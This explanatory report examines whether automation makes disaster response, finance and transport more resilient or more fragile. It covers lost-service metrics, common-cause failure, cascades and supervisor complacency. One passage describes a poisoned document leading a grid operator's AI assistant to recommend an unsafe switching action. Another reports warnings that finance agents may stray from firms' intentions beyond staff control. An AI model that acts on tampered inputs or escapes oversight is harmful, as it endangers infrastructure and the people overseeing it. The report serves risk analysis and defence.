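# Whether automation makes disaster response, finance and transport more resilient or more fragile, and how to judge

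## What it means for an automated service to fail gracefully

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. In disaster response, finance and transport, it ranges from a siren that sounds when a river gauge passes a set level to a driverless taxi. Operators adopt it mostly because, on an ordinary day, it can be cheaper, faster or safer than the people it replaces. The comparison may differ when the power, the network or the market fails, and the question then is whether the automated service loses more or less than the service it replaced.

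Resilience depends on how much service a disruption takes away and how fast that service returns. Two official definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, include both parts. Under one, a resilient information system keeps its essential capabilities even in a degraded state and then recovers in time for its mission. Under the other, resilience is the ability to reduce the magnitude or duration of disruptive events.

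A service is fragile if it tends to lose much of its function when conditions leave the range its designers planned for. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses "brittleness" for nearly the same property, a rapid fall or collapse in performance once events push a system past its boundaries. A fragile service can perform excellently inside its range, so a good record under ordinary conditions is weak evidence against fragility.

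Graceful failure means losing function gradually and safely, so that the most important tasks continue. An ambulance service that loses its dispatch software fails gracefully if staff keep sending crews to cardiac arrests by radio while callers with sprained ankles wait. A fallback is the people, equipment or simpler procedures that take over when the main system cannot work, in this case the staff, the radio and paper forms. Whether a fallback is adequate depends largely on its capacity, which is how much work it can do per hour compared with how much the disruption sends to it. Woods uses the word "saturation" for the point at which current demands have exhausted a unit's ability to respond. Past that point, even a modest further demand can cause collapse.

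### Measuring lost service

The standard way to put a number on resilience comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003 Bruneau and colleagues proposed to measure what a community loses in an earthquake as an area:

$$R = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[100 - Q(t)\right] dt$$

Q(t) is the quality of service at time t, as a percentage of normal. The disruption begins at t₀, and full service is back at t₁. The bracket is the shortfall at any one moment, and its integral, R, is the area between the line of normal service and the curve of actual service. A larger R means less resilience. With time in hours, R is in percent-hours, and dividing by 100 converts it to "full-service hours", the equivalent time with no service at all. If service drops at once by 60% and then recovers steadily over 10 hours, the area is a triangle of ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percent-hours, or 3 full-service hours.

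Researchers have since extended the formula beyond earthquakes. *Urban traffic resilience control* (2024) adapts it to city traffic, where the shortfall is the gap between actual and optimal vehicle density, and the area represents trips that drivers could have completed but did not. *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) applies it to share markets. The most useful change for judging automation is in *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022), where Q(t) represents the quality of the service instead of the state of the equipment. A dispatch centre with a dead telephone line provides no service, even if all its servers are running.

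An invented example shows what the measure catches and what it misses.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost in each failure | 20% | 100% |
| Length of each failure | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Frequency | ten times a year | once in five years |
| Loss per failure | 0.4 full-service hours | 20 full-service hours |
| Average loss per year | 4 full-service hours | 4 full-service hours |

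The two services are equal on the yearly average. They also tie on another common measure, the ratio of actual to expected service, which *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) lists alongside the lost-service area. Over five years, each delivers about 99.95% of the service it should. But most people who had to rely on one of them in an emergency would care which one it was.

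Part of the reason is the fallback. Suppose each service normally handles 1,000 tasks an hour and has a fallback that can handle 250. When Service A fails, 200 tasks an hour go to its fallback, which handles them all, so users lose nothing. When Service B fails, all 1,000 go to its fallback, and 750 go undone every hour for 20 hours. The same fallback capacity therefore prevents all of A's loss but at most a quarter of B's. If B's users wait instead of giving up, 15,000 tasks are in the queue when the main system comes back. With room for only 100 extra tasks an hour, the service needs another 150 hours, more than six days, to clear them.

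The order in which the fallback handles tasks also matters. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 hourly tasks are urgent. Staff who can identify the urgent tasks will complete all 200 and have capacity left over. If they take tasks as they arrive, they will complete about 50 of the urgent ones and leave 150 undone. R is the same in both cases, even though only the first failure is graceful.

Service B's failures are also harder to learn from because they are rare. Three years of records for Service A would contain about 30 failures, which is enough to learn from. If Service B's failures occur at random, there is about a 55% chance that it will have none in three years, so its operator could easily believe in good faith that it never fails.

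Judging an automated service therefore requires at least five measures: how often it fails, how severely, for how long, how many people each failure affects at once, and how much it harms other services. The number of people affected needs care, because a 20% loss of service may mean that everyone waits a little longer or that one user in five gets nothing. Harm to other services tends to grow with the length of the failure. A hospital that can work on paper for two hours may be in serious trouble after twenty, and a shop that cannot take card payments for a day may run out of customers with cash. A single average can still be useful for comparing two designs that fail in similar ways, but it is a poor guide to the question in dispute, which is how automation changes the way a service fails.

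### Rules, learned models and agents

"Automation" lumps together systems that fail quite differently. Three kinds are worth keeping apart.

**Fixed rules** are instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as sounding a siren when water rises above a set level or halting trading after prices fall by a set amount. A system that follows them does the same thing every time, even in cases the person who wrote them never thought of. Fixed rules are still used around newer technology. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites international safety guidance that describes placing simple non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

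**Learned models** learn their behaviour from data. They can handle situations too varied for anyone to write rules for, such as a street full of pedestrians. But their performance depends on how closely a new situation resembles the training data, and they may give a wrong answer with no outward sign of error.

**AI agents** are systems, usually built on a large language model, that plan and carry out a series of steps. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) describes them as using connected tools and acting under delegated authority, so the risk depends on what they can access as well as how capable they are. An agent's mistake can take effect in another system before anyone has read the agent's output.

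The most visible learned models are in transport. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, carried passengers on 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had about 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) gives the company's target as 20,000 by the end of 2027. That growth matters for the fourth item on the list above, the number of people affected at once, even if each car keeps getting safer.

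Finance has gone furthest with agents. Firms already use them for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that in a Cambridge survey of the industry, 23% of respondents were scaling agents up or had gone beyond that, and another 29% were running pilots. Most of this use is still outside trading, where fast automation long predates agents. AI in general is most commonly used for internal work such as software engineering and data management, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. The human traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) expect the risk of rogue agents to keep them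 in work for a while.

In disaster response, AI does more before and after the event than during it. Sharma and Pursiainen find that the literature focuses on anticipation, risk management and learning afterwards. During the crisis, AI mainly helps people understand what is happening, and it performs poorly in situations that have no good precedent in the data. They would keep people in command there, with the AI working within goals and limits that people set.

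### The service that automation replaced

A failure of an automated service proves little about automation unless we know how the older service would have handled the same disruption. The comparison should include the older service's own failures, because automation always looks fragile next to a perfect service. Nor should the baseline be no service at all, which would make automation look beneficial even if it performed worse than the older service.

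The UN's draft global rules of January 2026 require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). This is stricter than matching actual drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But it may be too lenient in another respect, because it describes one driver in one vehicle. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately. A thousand cars with the same software might each pass the test and still all stop on the same evening, a risk that comparison with one careful driver doesn't measure. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on real roads, which will provide more evidence (UN News, 2026).

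Older systems also fail, often for mundane reasons. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that during a run of outages at US banks, airlines and technology companies in November 2026, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed new technology that operators had pushed "on top of really old computer systems". On his account, both the old and the new technology contributed to the outages. People have limits too. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that under the stress of a crisis, people make more misjudgements, their attention narrows and they tolerate less complexity.

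The older service's record can also understate how much it depended on its staff. Woods argues that the people in charge generally underestimate how brittle their systems are, because staff notice trouble coming and quietly do extra work to cover the gaps. Job descriptions seldom include that work, so a manager who compares the automated service with the old one as documented will overlook it, and may eliminate it along with the jobs.

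The lost-service measure can also mislead because it sets normal service at 100%, whatever that amounts to. Suppose an insurer's old claims office handled 400 claims an hour after a storm and its automated successor handles 1,000. If the successor loses half its function, the measure shows a severe failure, although the service still handles 500 claims an hour, more than the old office at its best. Whether the failure is severe depends on how far people have come to rely on the 1,000. If the insurer has closed its branches and households now expect payment the same day, the fall to 500 does harm that the old 400 never did. The comparison therefore needs both the percentage of service lost and the number of claims still handled.

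### Why automation might help, and why it might hurt

Four factors strongly affect how a service behaves under stress. *Dependence on people* is how far normal operation still needs staff, such as the remote workers who answer a driverless car's requests for guidance. *Oversight* is whether anyone can notice that the automation is going wrong and stop it in time. *Fallback capacity*, as defined above, determines how much of the work gets done while the main system is down. *Security practice* is how operators protect, repair and update the service. Rushing this work can cause damage even without an attacker. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) attributes some of the November outages to hurried patches for flaws that AI had found.

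One argument that automation adds resilience is that it acts quickly. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, which can stop one electrical failure from causing the next. People can't react that fast, so requiring a human to approve each step would make the grid less safe. Software also monitors the ten-thousandth hour of sensor readings as closely as the first, and robots can inspect pipelines and subsea cables where sending people is dangerous or impossible. When a flood brings a surge of calls, software with spare computing power can take on the extra work in minutes, long before a call centre could hire and train a hundred people. Automation can also cover for staff when an epidemic or evacuation keeps them from work.

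Critics accept most of this, but only within the range of conditions for which engineers built and tested the system. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in truly new conditions, automated systems may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. Three further concerns are about how automation affects the service around it.

The first is shared faults. Copies of a model all have the same habits, unlike human clerks, whose habits differ slightly. *SoK*, a 2026 review of AI security in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, explains how a compromise anywhere in the chain of data, models, software and cloud services behind an AI system can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent units at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work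 of national financial authorities, has similarly warned that reliance on a few providers and on shared models could push financial institutions into acting alike in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

Lost skills are the second worry. People who no longer do a job get worse at it, and employers eventually stop hiring people who can do it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to displace human labour gradually and to leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. An emergency plan may then list a manual fallback for years after the staff have lost the ability to carry it out. Speed makes this worse. According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the board warned in its June 2026 report that agents could stray from a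 firm's intentions without staff being aware or able to intervene quickly.

The third is hidden dependence. Pendleton and colleagues describe a two-way dependence, in which AI helps to run power grids and communications networks and also needs electricity, water and telecommunications to work. Some organisations also depend on AI without knowing it. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff adopt without approval or any record, for instance to troubleshoot equipment. Managers who do not know that staff are using these tools cannot plan a fallback for them.

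These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are often about different failures. Automation's speed and attention help mainly with small, frequent failures like those of Service A. Shared faults and lost skills are more likely to cause failures like that of Service B. An automated service might prevent nearly all of its predecessor's daily losses but add a rare, total one. The size of that added loss depends heavily on whether the event that stops the automation also stops its fallback. In the example above, a fallback that shares a power supply or telephone network with Service B would have no capacity on the one day in five years when it is needed.

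## Theories of why failures stay small or spread

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow claimed that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident however hard their staff try to prevent one. Reliability engineers, physicists and economists have described other ways a small fault can become a large one. Most of this work was not about AI, but each theory depends on a condition that automation can change for better or worse.

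### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), describes systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a fault in the first can show up as a puzzling symptom in the second. An assembly line is much simpler, because a breakdown in the middle predictably stops the line. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast or so directly that there is no time to intervene.

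In a system with both properties, two or more small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that no safeguard covers, and the trouble will spread before anyone understands it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. Perrow credits a person who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

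Automation can make a service more or less complex, and more or less tightly coupled. It often adds feedback loops and replaces direct observation with readings on a screen, both of which Perrow lists as sources of complexity. An AI agent that reads from one database and writes to another creates a connection that may not appear on any diagram. Automation also tends to tighten coupling by removing delays, which is usually the reason for buying it. But Perrow also gives examples of technology that made systems safer by reducing complexity or loosening coupling. Jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and air traffic control became more loosely coupled once technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes. Similarly, a payment terminal that stores transactions during a network failure and sends them later is more loosely coupled than one that must contact the bank every time. The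 theory therefore predicts that automation helps where it adds slack or removes interactions, and hurts where it uses up slack to go faster.

In Perrow's theory, a system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central and local control at the same time. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, so control has to be central. But complexity produces odd combinations of small faults that only the people close to the equipment can make sense of, so they need control too. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without an expensive redesign.

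High-reliability theory, developed by a group at Berkeley, holds that training, learning from mistakes and a shared commitment to safety can keep even a complex, tightly coupled system safe. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates the research to the mid-1980s, when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began it and Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described how these organisations follow the chain of command on quiet days but, when the pace rises, pass decisions to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

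In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the Berkeley school's, using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as saying that the Berkeley school claims a well-designed organisation can make up for the weaknesses of the people in it, which he considers more plausible than naively assuming perfect rationality. Sagan nevertheless found that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. According to Perrow, the many organisations involved had interests of their own, which made training ineffective and often prevented them from learning from accidents.

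This doesn't settle the argument, because no American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and a near miss is also a case in which something prevented the accident. The same record can therefore support either side, depending on whether one counts close calls or catastrophes. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute because it says that accidents are inevitable but rare, which is compatible with thirty years without one. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on aerospace safety, finds limitations in both theories and proposes a systems approach instead.

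The dispute matters less for automation than it might seem, because the high-reliability reply relies on skilled people who notice small anomalies, have practised for bad days and have the authority to act. An operator that automates to employ fewer such people cannot use the Berkeley findings as a defence, particularly if Lisanne Bainbridge was right that automation erodes the skills needed to take over from it. The reply does support automation that relieves experts of routine work and leaves them in place.

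Perrow also reported substantial evidence against the more pessimistic view of how failures spread. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers and embedded chips could have failed at once because their software stored years as two digits. Failures occurred in cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights, but they stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, though widespread repairs beforehand and close monitoring on the night must partly explain the outcome.

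### Failures with a common cause

The usual protection against failure is a spare. If each of two units fails on 1% of days, and they fail independently, both will be down on one day in 10,000. Engineers have learned to distrust that figure, because the two units are seldom independent. The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, corrects for this with one extra number:

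$$P = \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2 + \beta p$$

P is the probability that both units fail, p is the probability that a given unit fails, and β is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause that disables both. The squared term, ((1 − β)p)², covers days when the two fail for separate reasons, and βp covers days when a common cause disables both. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, P is 0.000081 + 0.001, or 0.001081, about 11 times what it would be if the units failed independently. More than nine-tenths of the joint failures come from common causes, even though those causes produce only a tenth of each unit's failures.

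The formula also shows which remedies are worth paying for.

| Design | Chance that all units fail |
|---|---|
| Two units, p = 1%, β = 10% | 0.108% |
| The same, with a third identical unit | 0.100% |
| Two units, β cut to 1% | 0.020% |
| Two units, p cut to 0.1% | 0.010% |

Adding a third copy of a unit barely reduces the risk, because whatever takes out two copies will take out three. If the units failed independently, the third copy would cut the risk a hundredfold. Making each unit ten times as reliable cuts the risk only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if failures were independent. As the units become more reliable, common causes account for a growing share of the remaining risk.

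Using copies of one AI model raises β because they share the same training. An input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause it in the next, so using a second copy to check the first adds little. Two different models on one cloud service share its outages. An update can be worse than either, since it can install the same defect everywhere within minutes. A main system and its backup may also share data labelling, software libraries or hardware further down the supply chain that Thapa and colleagues describe, and few operators would know whether they do.

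Human-run offices can also fail from a common cause, such as a shared manual or a flu outbreak. But β may well be lower for two such offices than for two copies of a program, and this can offset much of their unreliability. Suppose that each office fails on 3% of days, three times as often as the automated unit, but that β is only 1%. Both offices are then down on 0.118% of days, close to the automated pair's 0.108%. These figures are invented, and the offices would lose far more service in single failures. However, most reliability statistics compare only p, which is not enough to determine which pair is less likely to fail completely.

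Adding spares can also change how people behave. Sagan argued that more guards at a nuclear site might make it less secure, through common-mode errors, shirking (each guard relies on the others) and overcompensation (managers take more risks because they feel protected). *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security force as it grew, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A reply, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts that larger forces can have harmful side effects but argues that this only shows the need to choose the number carefully. Extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Both points apply to a service in which a person and software check each other. If people relax each check because the other exists, both checks will miss the same errors, and β will rise even though the person and the software share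 no component.

On this theory, automation helps when it makes the units different from each other. An automated system should share fewer causes of failure with a human backup than with a second copy of itself, and the same applies to a learned model backed up by a simple rule. Buying from two vendors may help too, depending on how often their models make the same errors, which experiments can measure. Software can also contain shared faults quickly. An operator can send an update to 1% of machines first and have a program compare them with the rest and withdraw the update if they do worse.

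### Networks that depend on each other

A common cause affects several units directly, whereas in a cascade a failure spreads because one part depends on another. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) is the best-known mathematical treatment of cascades. It models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer, and each computer draws its electricity from one particular station. The links within each network are random.

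The collapse goes like this:

1. An accident destroys some of the power stations. The computers that depend on them lose power.
2. The loss breaks the power network into pieces. The model assumes that only the largest connected piece keeps working, so stations in the small fragments also stop.
3. The computers that depended on those stations stop too. This breaks up the computer network, and in different places, because its links follow a different pattern.
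4. Computers cut off from the largest piece of their own network stop working, and so do the stations that they control. The damage is now back in the power network, and the process repeats until a round causes no new failures or nothing is left.

A short formula gives the result. Let p be the share of nodes (stations or computers) that survive the accident, a the average number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. For a single network, S = p(1 − e^(−aS)). The bracket is the chance that a node has a connection to the working piece. When two networks depend on each other, a node needs a connection in both, so the bracket is squared:

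$$S = p\left(1 - e^{-aS}\right)^2$$

The square makes the collapse abrupt. In a single network, S shrinks smoothly to zero as the initial damage grows. With the square, a small S cannot sustain itself. If only 1% of nodes are working, a node has a low chance of being connected in one network, and its chance of being connected in both is that low number squared. Buldyrev and colleagues find that S falls to 1.2564/a and then drops straight to zero.

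The breaking point also comes much sooner. A single network keeps a working core as long as p is above 1/a, while the interdependent pair needs p above 2.4554/a. With an average of four links per node, the formulas give these results:

| Nodes lost in the accident | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
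| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The single network would not collapse until the accident had destroyed 75% of it. The pair survives a 35% loss with nearly half its function intact but collapses completely at 40%, so an operator who had seen it survive the smaller loss would have little warning. Near the threshold, the cascade also takes many more rounds, with small losses in each, so it can look as if it is dying out when it is leading to total collapse.

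Buldyrev and colleagues found that highly connected hubs make interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it stops working when that node does. By contrast, a single network with a few hubs withstands random failures well because most failures miss the hubs.

The theory applies most obviously to AI and the electricity and telecoms networks it helps to run, because each depends on the other. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which the failure of a single power station leads to a blackout across more than half of the system. Thapa and colleagues add that shared software and data let failures spread along routes that a map of cables and pipes would not show. In their example, an attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults.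 The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which puts stress on neighbouring systems and delays the repair.

The model leaves out most of what engineers do to prevent this. It has no batteries, repair crews or local generators, and it counts a town as without power if it is cut off from the main grid, even if the town has its own power plant. But it also leaves out another way failures spread, overload, in which the surviving lines fail because they have to carry the power from the failed ones. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts for any real grid. The shape of the curve probably does carry over. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later work, draws the same contrast between gradual failure in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent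 ones.

The remedy is to make fewer parts depend on the other network. In a follow-up paper in 2010, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed that if enough nodes can work without a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again. Automation can provide some of this independence. A traffic signal can keep working without the control centre if it reverts to a fixed timing plan when it loses contact, and automatic relays can cut a faulty section out of a power grid faster than any person could. Thapa and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems, which they call "bounded deployment". It means limited permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval for risky steps and a way to undo the AI's actions.

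### Robust yet fragile

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle use a toy forest to study what happens when a designer does everything right. The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards. If trees grow at random, yield rises with density up to a point and then falls, because most trees in a dense forest are connected and burn together. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks, which gives yields above 90%.

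The best design puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Its drawback is that the areas with few sparks become large unbroken blocks. In an invented example, a forest has 1,000 trees, half in the west and half in the east, and the owner can afford to divide it into ten blocks. In the past, 99% of sparks have landed in the west.

| | Five blocks in each half | Nine blocks in the west, one in the east |
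|---|---|---|
| Average loss, sparks as in the past | 100 trees | 60 trees |
| Average loss, sparks equally likely everywhere | 100 trees | 278 trees |
| Largest possible loss | 100 trees | 500 trees |

The second design is the best available on past evidence, so any manager could defend it, but it is much worse if the climate changes. In Carlson and Doyle's full model, too, large fires become more common than small ones when sparks start to land evenly on a forest designed for an uneven pattern. The design is also sensitive to tiny mistakes. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, whereas one extra tree in a random forest makes no difference. Carlson and Doyle describe computer networks as robust to the loss of a router but extremely sensitive to bugs in the network software.

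Automation makes this kind of optimisation easy. Scheduling software can work out how many ambulances a district needs on a typical Tuesday and move the rest, and a bank can do the same with its spare cash. A learned model also favours common cases, because training rewards accuracy on them much more than on rare ones. The people who used to do this work were worse at optimising and left unplanned slack, some of which turned out to be useful. But much of it was waste, and a service with poor average performance also does harm, because an ambulance parked where nobody needs it takes longer to reach patients elsewhere.

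Carlson and Doyle suggest accepting a little less than the maximum yield in return for protection against flaws and surprises, which they describe as common engineering practice. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* shows mathematically that if the designer gives extra weight to very large losses, the best design has far fewer of them. Software optimises whatever goal its owner sets, so an owner who includes the worst case in that goal could get a sturdier service than a human planner would produce. But somebody has to think of the worst case, or at least put a limit on how bad it can be. The authors also warn that their model forest, which has no firefighters, "is emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

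### Choices that suit each firm and hurt the group

Unlike the forest, which has one designer, finance has many firms that each design their own protection. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, Haldane and May argue that this was part of the problem before the 2008 crisis. Financial instruments grew more elaborate to improve returns for individual institutions, and almost nobody considered how they affected the stability of the whole system.

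Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, explain how prudent banks can all fail together. A bank reduces its own risk by spreading its money over many assets. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, a loss large enough to make one fail will make them all fail. In a simplified version with two banks and two assets, each asset has a 4% chance of a moderate loss and a 1% chance of a severe one in a given year. A bank that holds only one asset fails after either kind of loss. A bank that holds half of each survives one moderate loss but fails after two moderate losses or one severe loss.

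| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 5% | 2.15% |
| Chance that both fail | 0.25% | 2.15% |

Diversification has more than halved each bank's own risk of failure but made joint failure almost nine times as likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse two failures are than one. If a second failure does the same harm as the first, diversification is the better policy. But if customers of a failed bank can move to the surviving one, losing both is much more than twice as bad as losing one, and a regulator should want the banks to differ. The Financial Stability Board has warned that shared AI models could make banks alike in the same way.

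*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or use an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the second firm hires the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm has misjudged somebody, neither firm has another ranking to correct it.

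Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. At that level, the two firms would still hire better people overall if both relied on their own staff. Each firm considers its own gain and ignores that its better first pick leaves a poorer pool for its rival. The same reasoning would apply to lenders choosing borrowers. This kind of loss would never appear as an outage, because it lowers the quality of normal service, which the lost-service measure sets at 100%.

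*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when every firm makes its own best choice of hiring advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms. The proof considers the candidates whom the firms would hire in that best arrangement. If firms earlier in the hiring order have already hired people worth at least half of the total, the bound holds. Otherwise, at least half of the value is still available, and firms could capture it by switching their source of advice. Since no firm wants to switch, the people they hire must already be worth at least that much.

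The paper calls this reassuring, and it does rule out the worst outcomes people fear from monoculture in ordinary hiring. But losing half the value would still be a large loss. The guarantee also holds only if, for any two candidates, each source of advice is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. If a source violates this condition badly enough, there is no limit to the loss. A credit model trained in years of rising house prices may satisfy the condition until prices fall and then rank the riskiest borrowers as the safest, so the guarantee could disappear when a lender most needs it. The bound also adds up the value of individual decisions, so it gives no extra weight to many firms failing on the same day.

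A new algorithm can also increase variety. If ten lenders all use the same credit score and one switches to a different method, the group becomes less alike, even if the new method is no more accurate. Cheap AI could let small firms build their own models instead of paying to use a shared one, although models built from the same base model may differ less than the firms expect.

### The size of β and the degree of coupling

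All of these models can be used to work out what happens if β is 10%, or if every station needs its own computer, but not to find β for two real dispatch systems. An operator would need many years of its own records to estimate it. In the example with p = 1% per day, the two units would fail together about once in two and a half years if β were 10%, and about once in 14 years if it were 1%, so three years of records could hardly distinguish the two. Pooling the records of many operators would help, but less than it appears to, because a bad update that stops fifty of them on the same morning is one event, however many incident reports it produces.

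Coupling is somewhat easier to measure. Perrow mentions that Wolf and Berniker rated the complexity and coupling of chemical plants, and that the results supported the theory. For a single service, an engineer can disconnect a supplier and time how long the work continues, then compare that with how long staff need to step in. But some dependencies appear only under load. A thousand driverless cars may share one queue for human help yet look independent until enough of them need help at once.

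## Experiments on people who supervise automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make its human operators more important and their job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from automation is hard because skill fades without use. When experienced operators of a chemical plant change a setting, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while under a novice it swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something is already wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. The expert will also lack an up-to-date picture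 of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving, but an operator who takes over in response to an alarm has no time to do this.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

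Bainbridge also thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously", whereas some engineers wanted them to fail gracefully, declining gradually as people's performance tends to. A controller that keeps compensating for a leak hides the leak until it can no longer compensate. A system can fail both gradually and obviously if it gives up functions one at a time and announces each loss.

*Ironies of Automation* draws its argument from process plants and cockpits and gives little idea of how large each effect is. Later experiments have measured several of these effects.

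### Missed failures

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less after seeing it work well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a test for it with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions and missed some of them. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

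After about 20 minutes, the people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the failures it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant. This suggests that complacency depends largely on where people put their attention when they have other work. Moving attention away from a machine that seems steady may be sensible. But employers often automate so that one person can cover several jobs, and the participants did badly when they had other tasks besides monitoring.

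The sessions lasted 30 minutes, too short to test Bainbridge's claim about longer watches. Failures also have to be much more common in such experiments than in most control rooms, or there would be nothing to measure. People who see one failure in five years may well do worse than the participants did.

Researchers disagree about how far experts share the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that they do, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It also finds that experts are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid when it is wrong or to do nothing when it fails to prompt. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports more mixed evidence. Nine of the studies it collected found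 automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real work, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. Some of the laboratory effect may therefore arise because participants have little reason to check the automation. But an employee who has to approve 300 AI recommendations in a morning may also have little reason to check them.

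### Which skills fade

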